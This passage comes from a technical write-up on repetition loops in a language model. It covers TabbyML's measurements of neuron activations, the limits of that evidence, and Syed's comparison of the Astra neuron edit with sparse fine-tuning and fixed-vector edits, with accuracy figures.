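TabbyML recorded the edited neurons' activations in four loops and one control run. In the original model, these neurons were more active inside the loops, where the edit would add a push two to four times as large as in the rest of the same run.

TabbyML then ran the edited model on the repetitive text the original model had generated. The activity of the edited neurons in layer 19 fell from about 4.0 to 2.1. The share of loop tokens with a probability below 90 percent rose from 0.4 to 15.9 percent.

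Most tokens were thus still nearly certain, but a few uncertain ones may be enough to break the loop. In a loop of 50 tokens, about eight per cycle would now each have at least a 10 percent chance of being replaced when the model samples from the full distribution, so the chance of at least one different token per cycle would be 57 percent or more. In the original model, a token this uncertain would come up only about once in five cycles.

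Four loops are too few to show that this is typical, and TabbyML labels the evidence as correlation. The activations could also be high because the text is predictable, as in other studies of repetition neurons. The fall in certainty is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing two sets of weights on the same text, but it measures the effect of the whole edit. Subtracting the same direction from the same number of random neurons in layers 15 and 19 would show whether the choice of neurons matters or only the direction.

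### Stopping the loops without loop neurons

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reproduced the result and compared it with ordinary training. With the Astra edit and the MIT team's settings, the model finished its answer and got it right on 52.1 percent of the problems. Those settings include a presence penalty of 1.5, which works much like a repetition penalty, so the original model had failed even with that penalty in place.

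The edit needs a high token limit to work well. With a limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, the edited model finished and correctly answered only 6.7 percent of the problems, so many of its successes at the higher limit must come after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

As an alternative, Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using correct answers the model had generated for other problems. Training 140 to 139,750 weights this way took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. In a separate test with 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 15.4 percent to between 39.0 and 45.5 percent. Training 1,398 weights at random positions gave an accuracy of 16.3 percent, so the position of the weights mattered a great deal.

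The gradients were concentrated in the first three layers, on the one channel in each that varied least from token to token. Because these channels are nearly constant, changing the weights that multiply them amounts to adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Syed confirmed this by showing that adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels.

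A fixed vector is the same whether or not the text is repeating, so this edit does not rely on any neuron that detects loops. It may change how later layers respond to repetition, or make the model more likely to end its reasoning. An edit can stop loops without acting on the components that produce them, so the success of the Astra edit alone doesn't prove that its 64 neurons cause the loops.

The two edits together score higher than either does alone. Adding Syed's edit of 139,750 weights, at half strength, to the Astra edit raised the score at 32,768 tokens from 52.1 to 62.2 percent and halved the number of tokens used. Syed's half-strength edit alone scored 46.7 percent, so each edit helps with some problems that the other leaves unsolved.
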